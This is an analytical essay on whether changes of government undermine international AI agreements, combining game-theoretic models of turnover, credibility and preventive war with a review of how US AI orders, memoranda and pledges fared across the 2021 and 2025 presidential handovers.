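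The decision to intervene in Libya in 2011 was Obama's, and a president from the other party had negotiated Libya's disarmament. Obama could also point to Gaddafi's new attacks on Libyan rebels and protesters. North Korea's government still said that Libya had been tricked into disarming, and treated the episode as a lesson about the United States rather than about Obama. North Korea had its own reasons for keeping nuclear weapons, so the statement may have been a convenient justification, but such a justification can still damage a country's reputation if other governments find it plausible.

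Allies may draw similar conclusions. Myrick's *The Reputational Consequences of Polarization for American Foreign Policy* (2022) describes a survey experiment in Britain in which reminders of political division in the United States made people less willing to see Britain work with it in future, even though they were not responding to a particular broken promise. If allies lower their opinion of a country because its parties disagree, this hurts every president, including one who intends to keep every agreement.

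### The trouble with a clean slate

When foreign governments do not hold a new leader answerable for a predecessor's conduct, that leader can repair relations quickly. Biden, for example, soon brought the United States back into the Paris climate agreement, with no penalty for Trump's exit. But such a leader may also feel little duty to keep the predecessor's promises, which makes agreements easier to abandon.

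The dilemma is less severe than it first appears, because foreign governments can choose whom to hold responsible.

| Whom they hold responsible | A new leader who breaks an old promise | A new leader who follows a promise-breaker |
|---|---|---|
| The leader who made the promise | Pays little | Starts afresh |
| The leader who broke the promise | Loses their cooperation until leaving office | Starts afresh |
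| The country | Costs the country their cooperation, perhaps for decades | Inherits their distrust |

Punishing only the leader who breaks a promise gives successors a reason to keep their predecessors' promises without burdening those who had no part in the breach. Smith and McGillivray's model takes this approach, as long as foreign governments treat the promise as the country's but blame the leader for breaking it.

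Punishing the country for longer may add little deterrence. Suppose that a president who leaves an agreement gains 6 at once and loses 1 for every year in which other governments refuse to cooperate. A president with four years left in office loses 4, and so leaves the agreement. If the other governments extend the punishment to 20 years, the country loses 20, but still only 4 within the president's term. The longer punishment deters only a president who cares about what happens after leaving office. In Smith and McGillivray's model, it also removes voters' incentive to replace the president, because electing somebody else no longer restores cooperation.

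Foreign governments may find it hard to follow the rule in the middle row of the table. Refusing to cooperate also hurts the country that refuses, and American chips, markets and military protection are difficult to do without. A government that needs them may overlook a broken AI promise within months. If several countries agreed to punish a promise-breaker, each would be tempted to make a separate deal.

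AI could also weaken foreign punishment by reducing the need for foreign cooperation. Patell and Guest consider a country that gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power so large that it could impose its will on all rivals. Other states usually punish a promise-breaker by refusing something it will want later. A country with such an advantage might no longer want anything from them, or might take what it wanted. The gain from breaking a promise would also grow. In the earlier example, if the gain rose from 6 to 30, an audience cost of 10 would not stop even the president who had made the promise.

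Patell and Guest think that a country that dominated others would still give up the chance to prosper with their goodwill, but they doubt that this loss alone would be enough to deter it. Their main worry is promises about what a country will do once it has won the AI race. A promise to share test results or pause a training run falls due earlier, when even the leading country still needs suppliers, customers and allies, so foreign governments have more ways to punish a successor government for breaking it.

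Forgiveness is limited by what a rival has learned, as well as by power. The rival may not blame a new president for the last one's broken promise, but it has seen how easily the country changed course and will remember that when the new president offers a deal.

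## How rivals act when they expect a change of government

According to the argument from turnover, rivals who expect a new government to break a promise will refuse to cooperate in the first place. Game theorists who have modelled this choice have reached conflicting results. In some models, the prospect of a new government ends cooperation or starts a war. In others, it makes a rival more patient or more eager to sign an agreement.

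### Cooperation that a new government may end

Suppose that country A and its rival both promise to limit AI training, and each decides every year whether to keep its word. In any single year they face a prisoner's dilemma, so each does better by cheating. Over many years, cooperating can still be the better choice, because a country that cheats loses the other's cooperation in later years.

A country's yearly payoff is *R* when both cooperate, *P* when both cheat, and *T* when it cheats while the other cooperates, with *T* > *R* > *P*. The discount factor, *d*, is the value today of one unit of payoff next year. A's present government will cooperate until the rival cheats, but each year it has a probability *q* of being permanently replaced by a government that never cooperates. The rival sees the handover before its next move, so the new government cannot surprise it.

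1. Once cooperation has ended, for whatever reason, the rival gets *P* every year. Only what it earns above *P* can affect its choice.

2. If the rival cheats, it earns *T* − *P* above that level this year and nothing above it afterwards, because A stops cooperating.

3. If the rival cooperates, it earns *R* − *P* above that level this year. It earns the same next year only if A's government survives, which has a probability of 1 − *q*, and a payoff next year is worth only *d* times as much as one now. Each year therefore counts for *d*(1 − *q*) times as much as the year before.

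4. Over all future years, cooperation is worth (*R* − *P*) / (1 − *d*(1 − *q*)). The rival cooperates if this is at least *T* − *P*, which rearranges to

*d*(1 − *q*) ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*T* − *P*)

If *T* = 5, *R* = 2, *P* = 1 and *d* = 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.75, so *q* can be at most about 0.17. With no risk of a hostile takeover, cooperation would be worth 10 to the rival and cheating 4. With a yearly risk of 25 per cent, cooperation is worth only about 3.1, less than cheating. The rival therefore cheats in the first year, while the government that made the promise is still in office and keeping it.

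Known election dates make the condition for cooperation slightly stricter. A yearly risk of 17 per cent amounts to about 52 per cent over four years. With the same payoffs but a possible handover only every fourth year, the rival cooperates throughout only if the chance of a hostile successor at each election is at most about 41 per cent. The rival is most tempted to cheat in the last year before the vote.

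Whether cooperation can resume matters much more. Suppose a hostile government has a one in four chance each year of being replaced by one that would revive the deal, but only with a rival that had never cheated. The highest tolerable *q* then rises from 0.17 to about 0.54, because a rival that cheats also gives up the later cooperation. The Paris climate agreement worked somewhat like this when Biden rejoined it. An AI pause might not work this way, since a few years of racing could produce the systems it was meant to delay.

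Quick detection also helps. If the two countries could check on each other every month, a cheat would gain for only one month before losing the deal. With the same yearly discounting and one-twelfth of the yearly payoffs each month, the rival could tolerate a 24 per cent chance of a hostile takeover every month. But this assumes that a month of cheating brings only a month's worth of gain. If a single breach could decide the contest for good, the rival would have no later chance to punish it.

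### When one change of aims could be fatal

Patell and Guest model a contest that one broken promise could decide. State A is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI and promises not to use it to threaten its rival's survival. The rival then decides whether to start a preventive war to stop A before it becomes too strong. If the rival holds back, A gains the advantage and chooses whether to use it.

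A's government is "restrained" if it would gain nothing from using the advantage against the rival, and "aggressive" if it would gain something. Let *p* be the probability that a restrained government turns aggressive before the advantage arrives, *c* what the rival loses by fighting, and *V* what it loses if A uses the advantage against it. *V* is larger than *c*.

1. If the rival fights, it loses *c* for certain.

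2. If it holds back, it loses nothing with probability 1 − *p* and loses *V* with probability *p*. Its expected loss is *p* × *V*.

3. It therefore holds back only if *p* × *V* is at most *c*, or

*p* ≤ *c* / *V*

If the rival would lose 10 from war and 100 from being exploited, it holds back only when *p*, the chance of a shift, is at most 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, its expected loss from waiting is 5, which is less than the loss from war. At 20 per cent the expected loss is 20, so it fights even a government it knows to be peaceful. If the presidency will change twice before the advantage arrives, the rival holds back only if the risk at each change is no more than about 5 per cent.

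Both elections and changes of mind by sitting leaders contribute to *p*, so a country without elections could also fail this test.

The threshold depends on several strong assumptions. Patell and Guest assume that the rival is sure A will gain the advantage and that a war would prevent this, and that the rival has no milder options, such as sabotage, a better bargain or a faster AI programme of its own. They also assume that a newly aggressive government would ignore its predecessor's promise, although they show elsewhere in the paper that a penalty at least as large as the gain from dominance would stop even an aggressive government. A change of aims is therefore dangerous only if the new government wants dominance enough to accept the penalty. They expect ordinary political penalties to be too small, so they consider remedies such as handing valuable assets to a third party.

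It is also far from clear that AI could give any country such an advantage. Patell and Guest argue that a rival that doubts this would need less reassurance. If the rival puts the chance of the advantage at *a*, its expected loss from waiting falls to *a* × *p* × *V*, and the threshold becomes *c* / (*a* × *V*). The table applies this change and some others to the example.

| What the rival believes | Highest *p* at which it holds back |
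|---|---|
| A will certainly gain a lasting advantage | 10% |
| A has a 50% chance of gaining it | 20% |
| A has a 20% chance of gaining it | 50% |
| A has a 10% chance of gaining it, or less | Any |
| The advantage is certain but temporary, so exploitation would cost the rival only 40 | 25% |
| The advantage is certain, but war would cost the rival 50 | 50% |
| The advantage is certain, and there is a 5% chance that A is aggressive already | About 5% |

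A rival is more willing to wait if it doubts what AI can do, but less willing if it doubts A's present intentions, as the last row shows. The harm it expects from war matters just as much. A preventive attack on a nuclear power could do the attacker almost as much harm as the attack was meant to prevent, and few governments would choose it on a 10 per cent chance that a future president turns hostile. A rival unwilling to attack could still refuse an AI agreement out of the same fear, which would harm it much less than a war.

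### The turnover trap

A new leader can also cause trouble because rivals don't know how willing they are to fight. In *The Turnover Trap*, Wolford (2007) modelled bargaining in international crises between states whose leaders change. In the model, successive leaders can differ in this willingness, which he calls resolve, and only the leaders themselves know their own. Their chances of staying in office depend on how they bargain and how conflicts turn out.

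The trap works as follows.

1. A rival does not know whether the new leader would fight. If the leader is weak, pressure could win concessions for years, so a test seems worth the risk.

2. The new leader expects the test. Even one who would rather give way has a reason to act tough, because looking weak now would invite further demands later.

3. The rival cannot tell a bluff from real resolve. As each side tries to look tougher, a crisis can grow into a war that neither wanted.

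The trap arises only when the rival is uncertain about what the leader wants and the two are likely to deal with each other for a long time. A show of force will not change the mind of a rival that already knows what the leader wants, and a reputation is not worth a dangerous crisis if the leader may soon be gone. In *Same as the Old Boss?* (2021), Wu, Licht and Wolford argue that two of the four common kinds of transition meet both conditions.

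| New leader | Does the rival know what to expect? | Is the leader likely to last? | Trap expected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat with the predecessor's backers | Mostly, because the same groups limit both leaders | Yes, usually for a set term | No |
| Democrat with new backers | No | Yes, usually for a set term | Yes |
| Autocrat with the predecessor's backers | No, because the leader has great personal power over policy | Yes | Yes |
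| Autocrat with new backers | No | No, and rivals at home come first | No |

Wu and her co-authors tested this on disputes between strategic rivals from 1918 to 2007. In the two dangerous groups, disputes were less likely to escalate the longer a leader had been in office. In the other two groups, time in office made no such difference. *Turnover test*, an account of the research from Licht's university, Binghamton, gives an example that fits both dangerous groups. In 2017 Trump, who had just replaced a president from the other party, traded threats on Twitter with Kim Jong Un, who had inherited North Korea's regime from his father.

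The contrast between the groups is evidence that disputes did not calm down simply because all leaders gain experience, since that should have calmed them after every kind of transition. According to The World's *The leftovers* (2021), a two-part article on this research, changes of leader in democracies were still somewhat less dangerous overall than those in autocracies.

This is a problem for an agreement between the United States and China, because their most likely handovers are of the two dangerous kinds, a change of party in Washington and a successor from within the ruling party in Beijing. An AI agreement would also offer easy ways to test a new leader. China could delay an inspection to see how a new president responded, or the president could threaten to withdraw to look tough. Such moves could end the agreement even if both governments preferred to keep it.

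The finding only partly supports the idea that rivals withhold cooperation in advance, because the danger appears after a handover and fades as the two sides learn about each other. A rival that expected a difficult first year with each new president might still want a ten-year deal. Wu and her co-authors also studied disputes that might turn violent rather than the collapse of agreements.

### Favouring or attacking the present leader

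A rival that expects a tougher successor may grant concessions it could have avoided, to help the present leader stay in power. If it expects a softer successor, it may attack to hasten the present leader's removal. Wolford (2012) derives these predictions in *Incumbents, successors, and crisis bargaining*, using a model in which new leaders can renegotiate the settlements they inherit and an incumbent's survival in office depends on how well the bargaining goes.

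By this reasoning, a Chinese government that feared a more hostile American successor could offer the sitting president better terms on AI. But *Wars of Succession* (Wolford 2018) later modeled the same sequence of a soft incumbent and a tough successor, and found that the rival may attack the incumbent despite knowing that the incumbent prefers peace.

The reversal follows from two assumptions. The first is that the tougher leader would do better in a war, so the rival's bargaining position will get worse after the handover. The second is that a decisive war now could secure a settlement that the successor could not reopen. Without some way to lock in gains, attacking early would achieve little. In AI policy, a rival might be able to lock in gains less violently, such as by stockpiling chips before a stricter president takes office.

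### When waiting for a new government pays

According to Robert Schub's *When Prospective Leader Turnover Promotes Peace* (2020), a state that faces a hostile neighbour has to keep arming to deter it, and if this becomes expensive enough, war may look cheaper. Schub argues that the possibility that the neighbour's next leader might be easier to live with can persuade the state to put up with the expense for a while longer.

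To see why, suppose that deterring country A costs its rival 8 a year, that a war would cost 60 once and end the need for deterrence, and that the discount factor is again 0.9.

1. If A's government will never change, peace costs 8 / (1 − 0.9) = 80 in total. War is cheaper, so the rival fights.

2. Now suppose that A will have a new government next year. There is an even chance that deterrence will then cost only 2 a year and an even chance that it will cost 14. The average is still 8.

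3. If the rival waits, it pays 8 this year. A friendly successor would bring the cost of all later years down to 20. If the successor is hostile, the rival can fight then, at a cost of 60.

4. Waiting therefore costs 8 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 60) = 44. This is less than 60, so the rival keeps the peace.

Waiting helps a rival even when the new government is no friendlier on average than the old one, because the rival benefits fully from a good successor and can limit its losses from a bad one. PoliSciData's *When Leadership Uncertainty Encourages Peace*, a summary of Schub's article, adds that waiting can still help even if the expected cost of peace rises.

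Schub compared past leadership turnover, military spending and the start of wars among rival states. According to the second part of *The leftovers*, when an opponent spent heavily on its military, the chance of war in any given year was about 2 percentage points lower if the opponent had changed leaders twice in the past ten years than if it had not changed leaders at all. When the opponent spent little, turnover had no measurable effect. The theory predicts this pattern, but past turnover is only a rough guide to what a rival expects, and countries that change leaders often may differ from others in many ways.

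Schub's result and Patell and Guest's can both hold, because turnover encourages patience only if the rival can still protect itself once it sees who has taken over. Suppose that a hostile successor in the example would become too strong to fight. The rival would then lose 14 a year indefinitely, a discounted total of 140. The expected loss from waiting would be 8 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 140) = 80, so the rival would fight now, even though the chance of a good successor is the same as before.

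With some AI promises, a rival can wait to respond until a new government breaks them. If a new US president cancelled an exchange of test results, China could stop sharing its own the same week and would have lost little by waiting. But if the new president inherited overwhelming military power, it might be too late for China to respond.

### Deals before an election

An approaching election can also make governments rush to settle a matter before power changes hands. In *Reelection and Renegotiation* (Buisseret and Bernhardt 2018), a foreign government offers payments or other benefits to a country that takes part in a joint project. The two governments negotiate before an election and can renegotiate after it, but the original agreement stands unless both accept a change.

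If the talks cannot affect the vote, the governments sign whenever the project benefits them jointly in the first period, regardless of who is likely to win. But if voters respond to the deal, generous terms give them something to protect and make them more willing to keep a government that would protect it. The foreign government and a friendly incumbent therefore both gain from good terms shortly before an election, and may even sign a deal that would not otherwise be worth having.

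A hostile incumbent has the opposite incentive. Voters may want a tough negotiator while they hope to get more from the foreign government, but they need one less once they have a good deal. A hostile incumbent therefore becomes harder to reach an agreement with near an election.

A new government may also want to renegotiate an agreement rather than leave it. *Reelection and Renegotiation* gives the example of Britain's Labour Party, which came to power in 1974 after promising to renegotiate the terms on which a Conservative government had joined the European Economic Community. Other members made concessions, and Britain stayed in. A rival that expects renegotiation may still sign an agreement, but hold back some concessions for the later talks.

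In *International Negotiations in the Shadow of Elections*, Melnick and Smith (2022) consider an election in a country with a soft party in office and a hard-line opposition. They work out when a foreign power should demand large concessions, demand moderate ones, or wait and make no deal.

The soft party would keep either deal. The hard-liners would keep the moderate deal but threaten to leave the demanding one. The foreign power would then give up all its concessions to save the agreement. If there is no deal before the vote, the foreign power can later demand as much as the winner will accept. The table applies the paper's payoffs to three cases in which the deal does not affect the vote.

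| Weight of the period after the election | Soft party's chance of winning | Demanding deal | Moderate deal | No deal until after the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the period before | 70% | **2.13** | 1.67 | 0.58 |
| 2 times the period before | 30% | 1.42 | **1.67** | 0.31 |
| 10 times the period before | 50% | 5.33 | 6.11 | **6.22** |

When the hard-liners are likely to win, the foreign power settles for a deal that both political parties would keep. It waits only when the election is so soon that the time before it matters little. For AI, this suggests that fear of turnover may make agreements more modest without preventing them. Modest terms would suit a promise to exchange safety information, but a limit on AI training may have to be strict to be of any use.

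Evidence for the hurry effect is mixed. Rickard and Caraway (2014), cited by Buisseret and Bernhardt, found that the International Monetary Fund demanded milder labour-market reforms for loans negotiated within six months of an election in the borrowing country. But Kleine and Minaudier (2017), in *Negotiating under Political Uncertainty*, found that upcoming national elections made agreement in the European Union significantly less likely. The effect was strongest when the election was close, and larger in big member states.

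These findings can both be right. A borrower who needs a loan cannot easily wait, while EU governments often can. Buisseret and Bernhardt also expect hostile governments to delay, so an average across friendly and hostile governments could fall even if some hurried. A US–China agreement on AI would resemble the EU case because both governments could put it off, and US presidential elections are usually close.

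An outgoing government may also hurry to act alone before it leaves office. Liu and Mei's *Intervention in the Shadow of Leadership Turnover* models a leader who supports an ally in a war and expects a less willing successor. The leader increases support before leaving, which encourages the ally to escalate. The escalation may succeed and improve both countries' positions, or fail and put pressure on the successor to help after all. Their example is Biden's decision, after Trump had won the 2024 election, to let Ukraine strike Russian territory with American weapons. A rival may therefore have to prepare for a last-minute move by the outgoing government as well as for its successor.

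### Elections as a reason to cooperate

Leaders who have to face voters may be more reliable partners than leaders who rule indefinitely. In *Policymakers' horizon and the sustainability of international cooperation*, Conconi and Sahuguet (2009) modelled relations between two countries as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They found that cooperation can be easier to sustain when leaders serve limited terms but can be re-elected than when they stay in power forever, because the hope of re-election disciplines them. In the working-paper version, they found that the most efficient form of cooperation was possible only if leaders could stand again. Second-term American presidents cannot, so a rival cannot count on the hope of re-election to discipline them.

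Political instability and polarisation can increase the number of countries that sign a treaty. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties*, consider environmental policy, where politicians want future governments to be responsible but are tempted to spend and consume while in office themselves. A treaty lets them restrain those later governments, which is more attractive when they are likely to lose power to opponents with very different aims.

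The model is less useful for AI than it first seems. The effect is strongest when a country's policy has limited consequences abroad, but the main argument for an AI treaty is that one country's accident or breakthrough could harm everyone. The effect also requires treaties that bind later governments, so a president who can sign a treaty alone gains little from it if the next president can withdraw alone.

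According to *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016), a leader seeking re-election may prefer a treaty that a successor might break, because a treaty gives voters a reason to prefer the leader who signed it only if others would not keep it. The published version adds that such treaties tend to be overambitious and to rely too little on sanctions. A rival offered a sweeping AI agreement a few months before an election would have good reason to look closely at its penalties.

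### What decides whether turnover hurts or helps

| Assumption | Turnover hurts cooperation if | Turnover helps cooperation if |
|---|---|---|
| Time to respond | A hostile successor could do lasting damage before the rival reacts | The rival can see who takes over and still protect itself |
| Likely successor | The next government will probably be more hostile | The next government could be friendlier |
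| Resuming the deal | One hostile government ends it for good | A later government can revive it |
| Effect on the vote | Signing would cost the friendlier party support | A good deal would help the friendlier party win |

The time a rival has to respond matters most for AI because it differs so much from one promise to another. A rival that exchanges test results can stop as soon as the other side does. If the other side breaks a pause on training, the rival can restart its own programme, but only if it finds out soon enough and has kept the necessary chips and staff. It cannot protect itself in either way when the promise is about how a country will use a decisive advantage, so even a small chance of a hostile successor can prevent cooperation.

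The likely successor matters mainly when a rival finds the present government difficult. A rival that gets on well with the present government has more to lose from an election, as in the repeated game, where every new government is hostile. If relations are bad, an election offers some hope of improvement, as in Schub's model. An election could therefore discourage a rival from signing an agreement with a friendly president or from attacking a hostile one.

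## What happened to US AI policies when presidents changed

A rival deciding how far to trust an American AI promise can look at what happened to earlier ones. Since presidents began issuing orders on AI, the presidency has changed parties twice, in January 2021 and January 2025. Joe Biden left Donald Trump's AI orders in force, but agencies were slow to carry them out. Agencies continued much of the work required by Biden's main AI order even after Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

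### The AI orders that Biden inherited

Trump signed two main orders on AI in his first term. Executive Order 13859, of February 2019, launched the American AI Initiative to promote research. Executive Order 13960, of December 2020, set principles for agencies' use of AI and required them to keep inventories of those uses. Congress then wrote the research initiative into law through the National AI Initiative Act, according to Axios' *What's next for the AI executive order* (2024). The act was part of a defence bill that Trump vetoed for reasons unrelated to AI, and Congress overrode the veto on 1 January 2021. On 12 January, eight days before Trump's term ended, the White House opened an office to run the initiative, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *White House launches the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office* (2021).

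Biden revoked many of Trump's other orders in his first weeks, including several on federal regulation, but kept these. Lynne Parker, who directed the new office, stayed in the job. In June 2021 the administration set up a task force, which Parker co-chaired, to plan a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers. The White House announcement *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2021) presents this as carrying out the 2020 act. Biden also kept a cybersecurity order that Trump signed on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. Biden later built on that order when he asked for rules on foreign customers who train large AI models through American cloud companies.

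The record on implementation was weaker, which a foreign government would have missed if it had checked only whether Biden had revoked any AI policies. The AI in Government Act, which Trump signed in December 2020, required the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to tell agencies how to use and buy AI. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that OMB had still not issued the guidance in December 2023, and that some agencies' inventories of their AI uses were incomplete or inaccurate. Researchers at Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, also found that the government had carried out its earlier AI orders inconsistently.

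By July 2025, GAO counted 94 current government-wide federal AI requirements. They came from 14 documents, which the table sorts by type and presidency.

| Type of document | First Trump term | Biden | Second Trump term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutes | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Executive orders | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| OMB guidance | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The only AI policies left from Biden's presidency are statutes. Trump's first-term AI orders survived Biden's four years in office, but their survival after January 2025 is much weaker evidence that such orders last, because Trump would have had to revoke orders he had signed himself.

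GAO also lists a government subcommittee on AI that dates from May 2016, under President Barack Obama, and has outlasted three changes of party. One of its listed duties is to make AI part of efforts to increase diversity in the federal workforce. Trump ordered agencies to end such efforts in January 2025, so the subcommittee probably no longer carries out all of its listed duties.

### How Trump took the 2023 order apart

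Biden's Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave agencies more than 100 tasks. Trump revoked it without saying what should replace it. Three days later, on 23 January 2025, he signed Executive Order 14179, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which set out a procedure for dealing with what agencies had already done:

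1. The president's advisers on science, AI and national security review every action that agencies took under Biden's order.
2. They identify any that may conflict with the new policy, which is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".
3. Agencies suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allows, and grant exemptions while they do so.
4. OMB revises its two AI memoranda within 60 days.

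The test in step 2 was loose enough for officials to keep anything they thought would help American AI.

Much of the work required by Biden's order was finished before the order ended. The order lasted 448 days, and most of its tasks had deadlines of a year or less. The Treasury, for example, had 150 days to publish advice for banks on AI and cybersecurity, and that advice outlasted the order. Such work is hard to count as either surviving or lost, because nobody in the new administration had to decide whether to continue it.

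Some work had never depended on Biden's order. The government's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that use AI, came out nine months before the order, and Congress had called for it in the 2020 act. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) describes the framework as still in effect. But the AI Safety and Security Board, which the Department of Homeland Security created under the order, lost all its members in January 2025, when the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees.

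Outsiders could predict much of this. In the same week, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, which expected completed documents to survive, a proposed reporting rule to fail, and the AI Safety Institute to be renamed and put more emphasis on innovation and American leadership. It also doubted that the National AI Research Resource pilot would close soon, even though the pilot had begun under Biden's order. All of these forecasts were right. The National Science Foundation kept the pilot going and in 2025 invited bids to run a permanent version.

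If an advocacy group could make these forecasts, a foreign government could too. It can discount vulnerable promises more heavily than others instead of dismissing every promise because an election is coming.

### Safety reports from AI developers

The most demanding part of Biden's order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to require reports from companies developing the most powerful models. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers had to report their training plans, their measures to protect model weights, and the results of their own safety tests.

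Commerce was already collecting such reports by October 2024, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). It proposed a regulation in September 2024 to make the reporting regular, but Biden left office before the regulation was final. Some Republicans in Congress had objected to using a defence law to collect the reports. Trump's general freeze on new regulations stopped the proposal on his first day. The freeze also applied to the proposed rule on cloud companies' foreign customers.

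If Commerce had finished the rule in time, Trump probably could not have ended the reporting in a day.

No federal requirement replaced Biden's, but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that California and New York have since passed laws on frontier models. Both states adopted his threshold of 10^26 operations, so it still helps determine which companies have safety duties, even though the federal government no longer uses it.

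### Rules for the government's own use of AI

OMB's March 2024 memorandum required agencies to appoint chief AI officers, publish inventories of their AI systems and follow minimum safeguards when a system could affect people's rights or safety. In April 2025 OMB replaced both that memorandum and a companion one on buying AI. IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards* reports that the White House said the new versions "fundamentally shift perspectives and direction from the prior Administration".

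The law firm Perkins Coie compared the documents and concluded that OMB's new memoranda preserve much of the earlier framework, including the chief AI officers, governance boards, inventories and minimum safeguards. OMB merged "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into a single "high-impact" category and dropped the separate duty to look for and reduce discrimination. ML Strategies (2025) explains that chief AI officers must now promote AI more actively. But Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies* shows that agencies must still offer people remedies or appeals when AI contributes to a decision about them, and must stop using high-impact systems that fail the minimum standards.

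Statutes account for some of this continuity. The AI in Government Act requires OMB to issue guidance whoever is president, so Trump could replace Biden's memoranda but could not leave agencies without any. A 2022 statute requires the inventories, which began with Trump's 2020 order. Experienced officials may also have helped. Parker, who had run the AI initiative office under both presidents, was back at the White House in 2025 and publicly defended the new memoranda.

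A new administration has reason to exaggerate its break with the old one, because its supporters voted for a change. Rivals who rely on its announcements may conclude that American commitments are more fragile than they are.

### The AI Safety Institute's new name and mission

The Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, just after Biden signed his order, to test advanced models and write guidance on making them safe. The institute helped carry out the order, but Commerce had created it under older legal powers, so revoking the order did not close it. More than 45 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon, had asked Congress to establish the institute in law.

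The US AI Safety Institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. On 3 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre kept the job of testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its new duties were to assess foreign rivals' AI systems and to defend American companies against foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome. Its stated mission no longer included individual rights.

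The testing changed less than the institute's name. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after their release. In September 2025, three months after the renaming, both companies described recent joint testing with the centre. The government kept this part of its promise to test powerful models, although the testing still depended on the companies' consent.

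### Orders and memoranda from Biden's last months

Trump's first-day list of revocations, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), left out two orders that Biden had signed in his final week.

On 14 January 2025 Biden issued an order offering federal land for large AI data centres, on condition that developers brought new clean power to supply them. Trump revoked it in July, but his replacement, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401* reproduces, also offers federal land, including sites on military bases. The new order drops the clean-power condition, speeds up environmental reviews, and supports gas, coal and nuclear power.

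Biden's cybersecurity order of 16 January had a short section on AI. In June 2025 Trump amended the order instead of revoking it. He kept instructions to share data for research on cyber defence and to track flaws in AI software, but removed a pilot project on using AI to protect energy infrastructure.

It is less clear what became of the national security memorandum on AI that Biden signed in October 2024. The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute AI companies' main contact for voluntary testing and told the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop classified tests of how much AI models could help with cyberattacks. Trump's first-day order gave his national security adviser 45 days to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind. By June 2026 Trump was issuing his own AI instructions to the Pentagon, but the NSA's testing role, at least, was about to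 become more important.

### The companies' pledges of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release, share information about risks and develop ways of marking AI-generated content. The group later grew to sixteen. The revocation did not affect these pledges, because they were commitments by the companies rather than the government. The companies had said they intended to keep them until regulations covered largely the same issues.

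A change of president can still weaken a pledge of this kind, since a new administration may not care whether companies keep it. In early 2025 Anthropic removed a description of the pledges from its website, but then told reporters that it remained committed to them. Whether the substance of the pledges survives depends on each company.

### International pledges

Trump's first administration endorsed the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, in May 2019. Biden's administration continued to support them. Biden's international pledges had mixed outcomes after 2025.

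The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair and nine other members. The United States remained a member, but in December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain also took over as coordinator. The members still work together on testing methods.

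The Council of Europe's AI convention was the first treaty on AI meant to be legally binding. Biden's administration signed it in September 2024 but never sent it to the Senate, and the United States has not ratified it. Trump did not need to withdraw, because the country had not yet taken on the treaty's main obligations.

In February 2023, the State Department launched a political declaration on military AI that sets out principles such as human accountability and careful testing. Nearly 60 countries endorsed it. The declaration is not binding, and Trump did not formally withdraw from it when he took office. But in February 2026, at a summit on military AI in Spain, the United States declined to join a new declaration that 35 other countries endorsed.

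Under President Biden, the United States signed the joint statements at the first two global AI summits, in Britain in 2023 and South Korea in 2024. The Trump administration refused to sign the one in Paris in February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. A year later in New Delhi, the administration joined nearly 90 countries and organisations in signing a declaration. This was at most a partial reversal, because the declaration was voluntary and largely about spreading the benefits of AI, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, used the summit to reject global governance of AI.

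### The outcomes compared

The first four commitments in the table date from Trump's first term, before the 2021 handover, and the others date from Biden's presidency, before the 2025 handover.

| Commitment | Date | Legal form | Main beneficiaries | Outcome | Survival in content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Initiative | Feb 2019 | Executive order, then statute | Researchers | Kept | Yes |
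| OECD principles | May 2019 | Political statement | AI users and companies | Kept | Hard to measure |
| Principles and inventories for agencies' AI | Dec 2020 | Executive order, with inventories later in statute | People who deal with agencies | Kept | Weak at first, stronger from 2024 |
| National AI Initiative Act | Jan 2021 | Statute | Researchers | Kept | Yes |
| Declaration on military AI | Feb 2023 | Political statement | Civilians and other armed forces | Kept in name | Doubtful |
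| Company pledges | From July 2023 | Voluntary statements | General public | Kept in name | Varies by company |
| Developer reporting | Oct 2023 | Executive order | General public | Revoked | Only in some state laws |
| AI Safety Institute | Nov 2023 | Office under existing powers | AI companies and the public | Renamed and rewritten | Testing continues with narrower aims |
| Joint statements at AI summits | 2023–24 | Political statements | General public | Lapsed | Little |
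| Research resource pilot | Jan 2024 | Programme under an executive order | Researchers | Kept | Yes |
| OMB rules for agencies | Mar and Sept 2024 | Memoranda | People who deal with agencies | Rewritten | Mostly |
| Council of Europe convention | Sept 2024 | Signed treaty without ratification | People affected by AI decisions | Lapsed | Never took full effect |
| National security memorandum | Oct 2024 | Presidential memorandum | Security agencies | Under review from Jan 2025 | Unclear |
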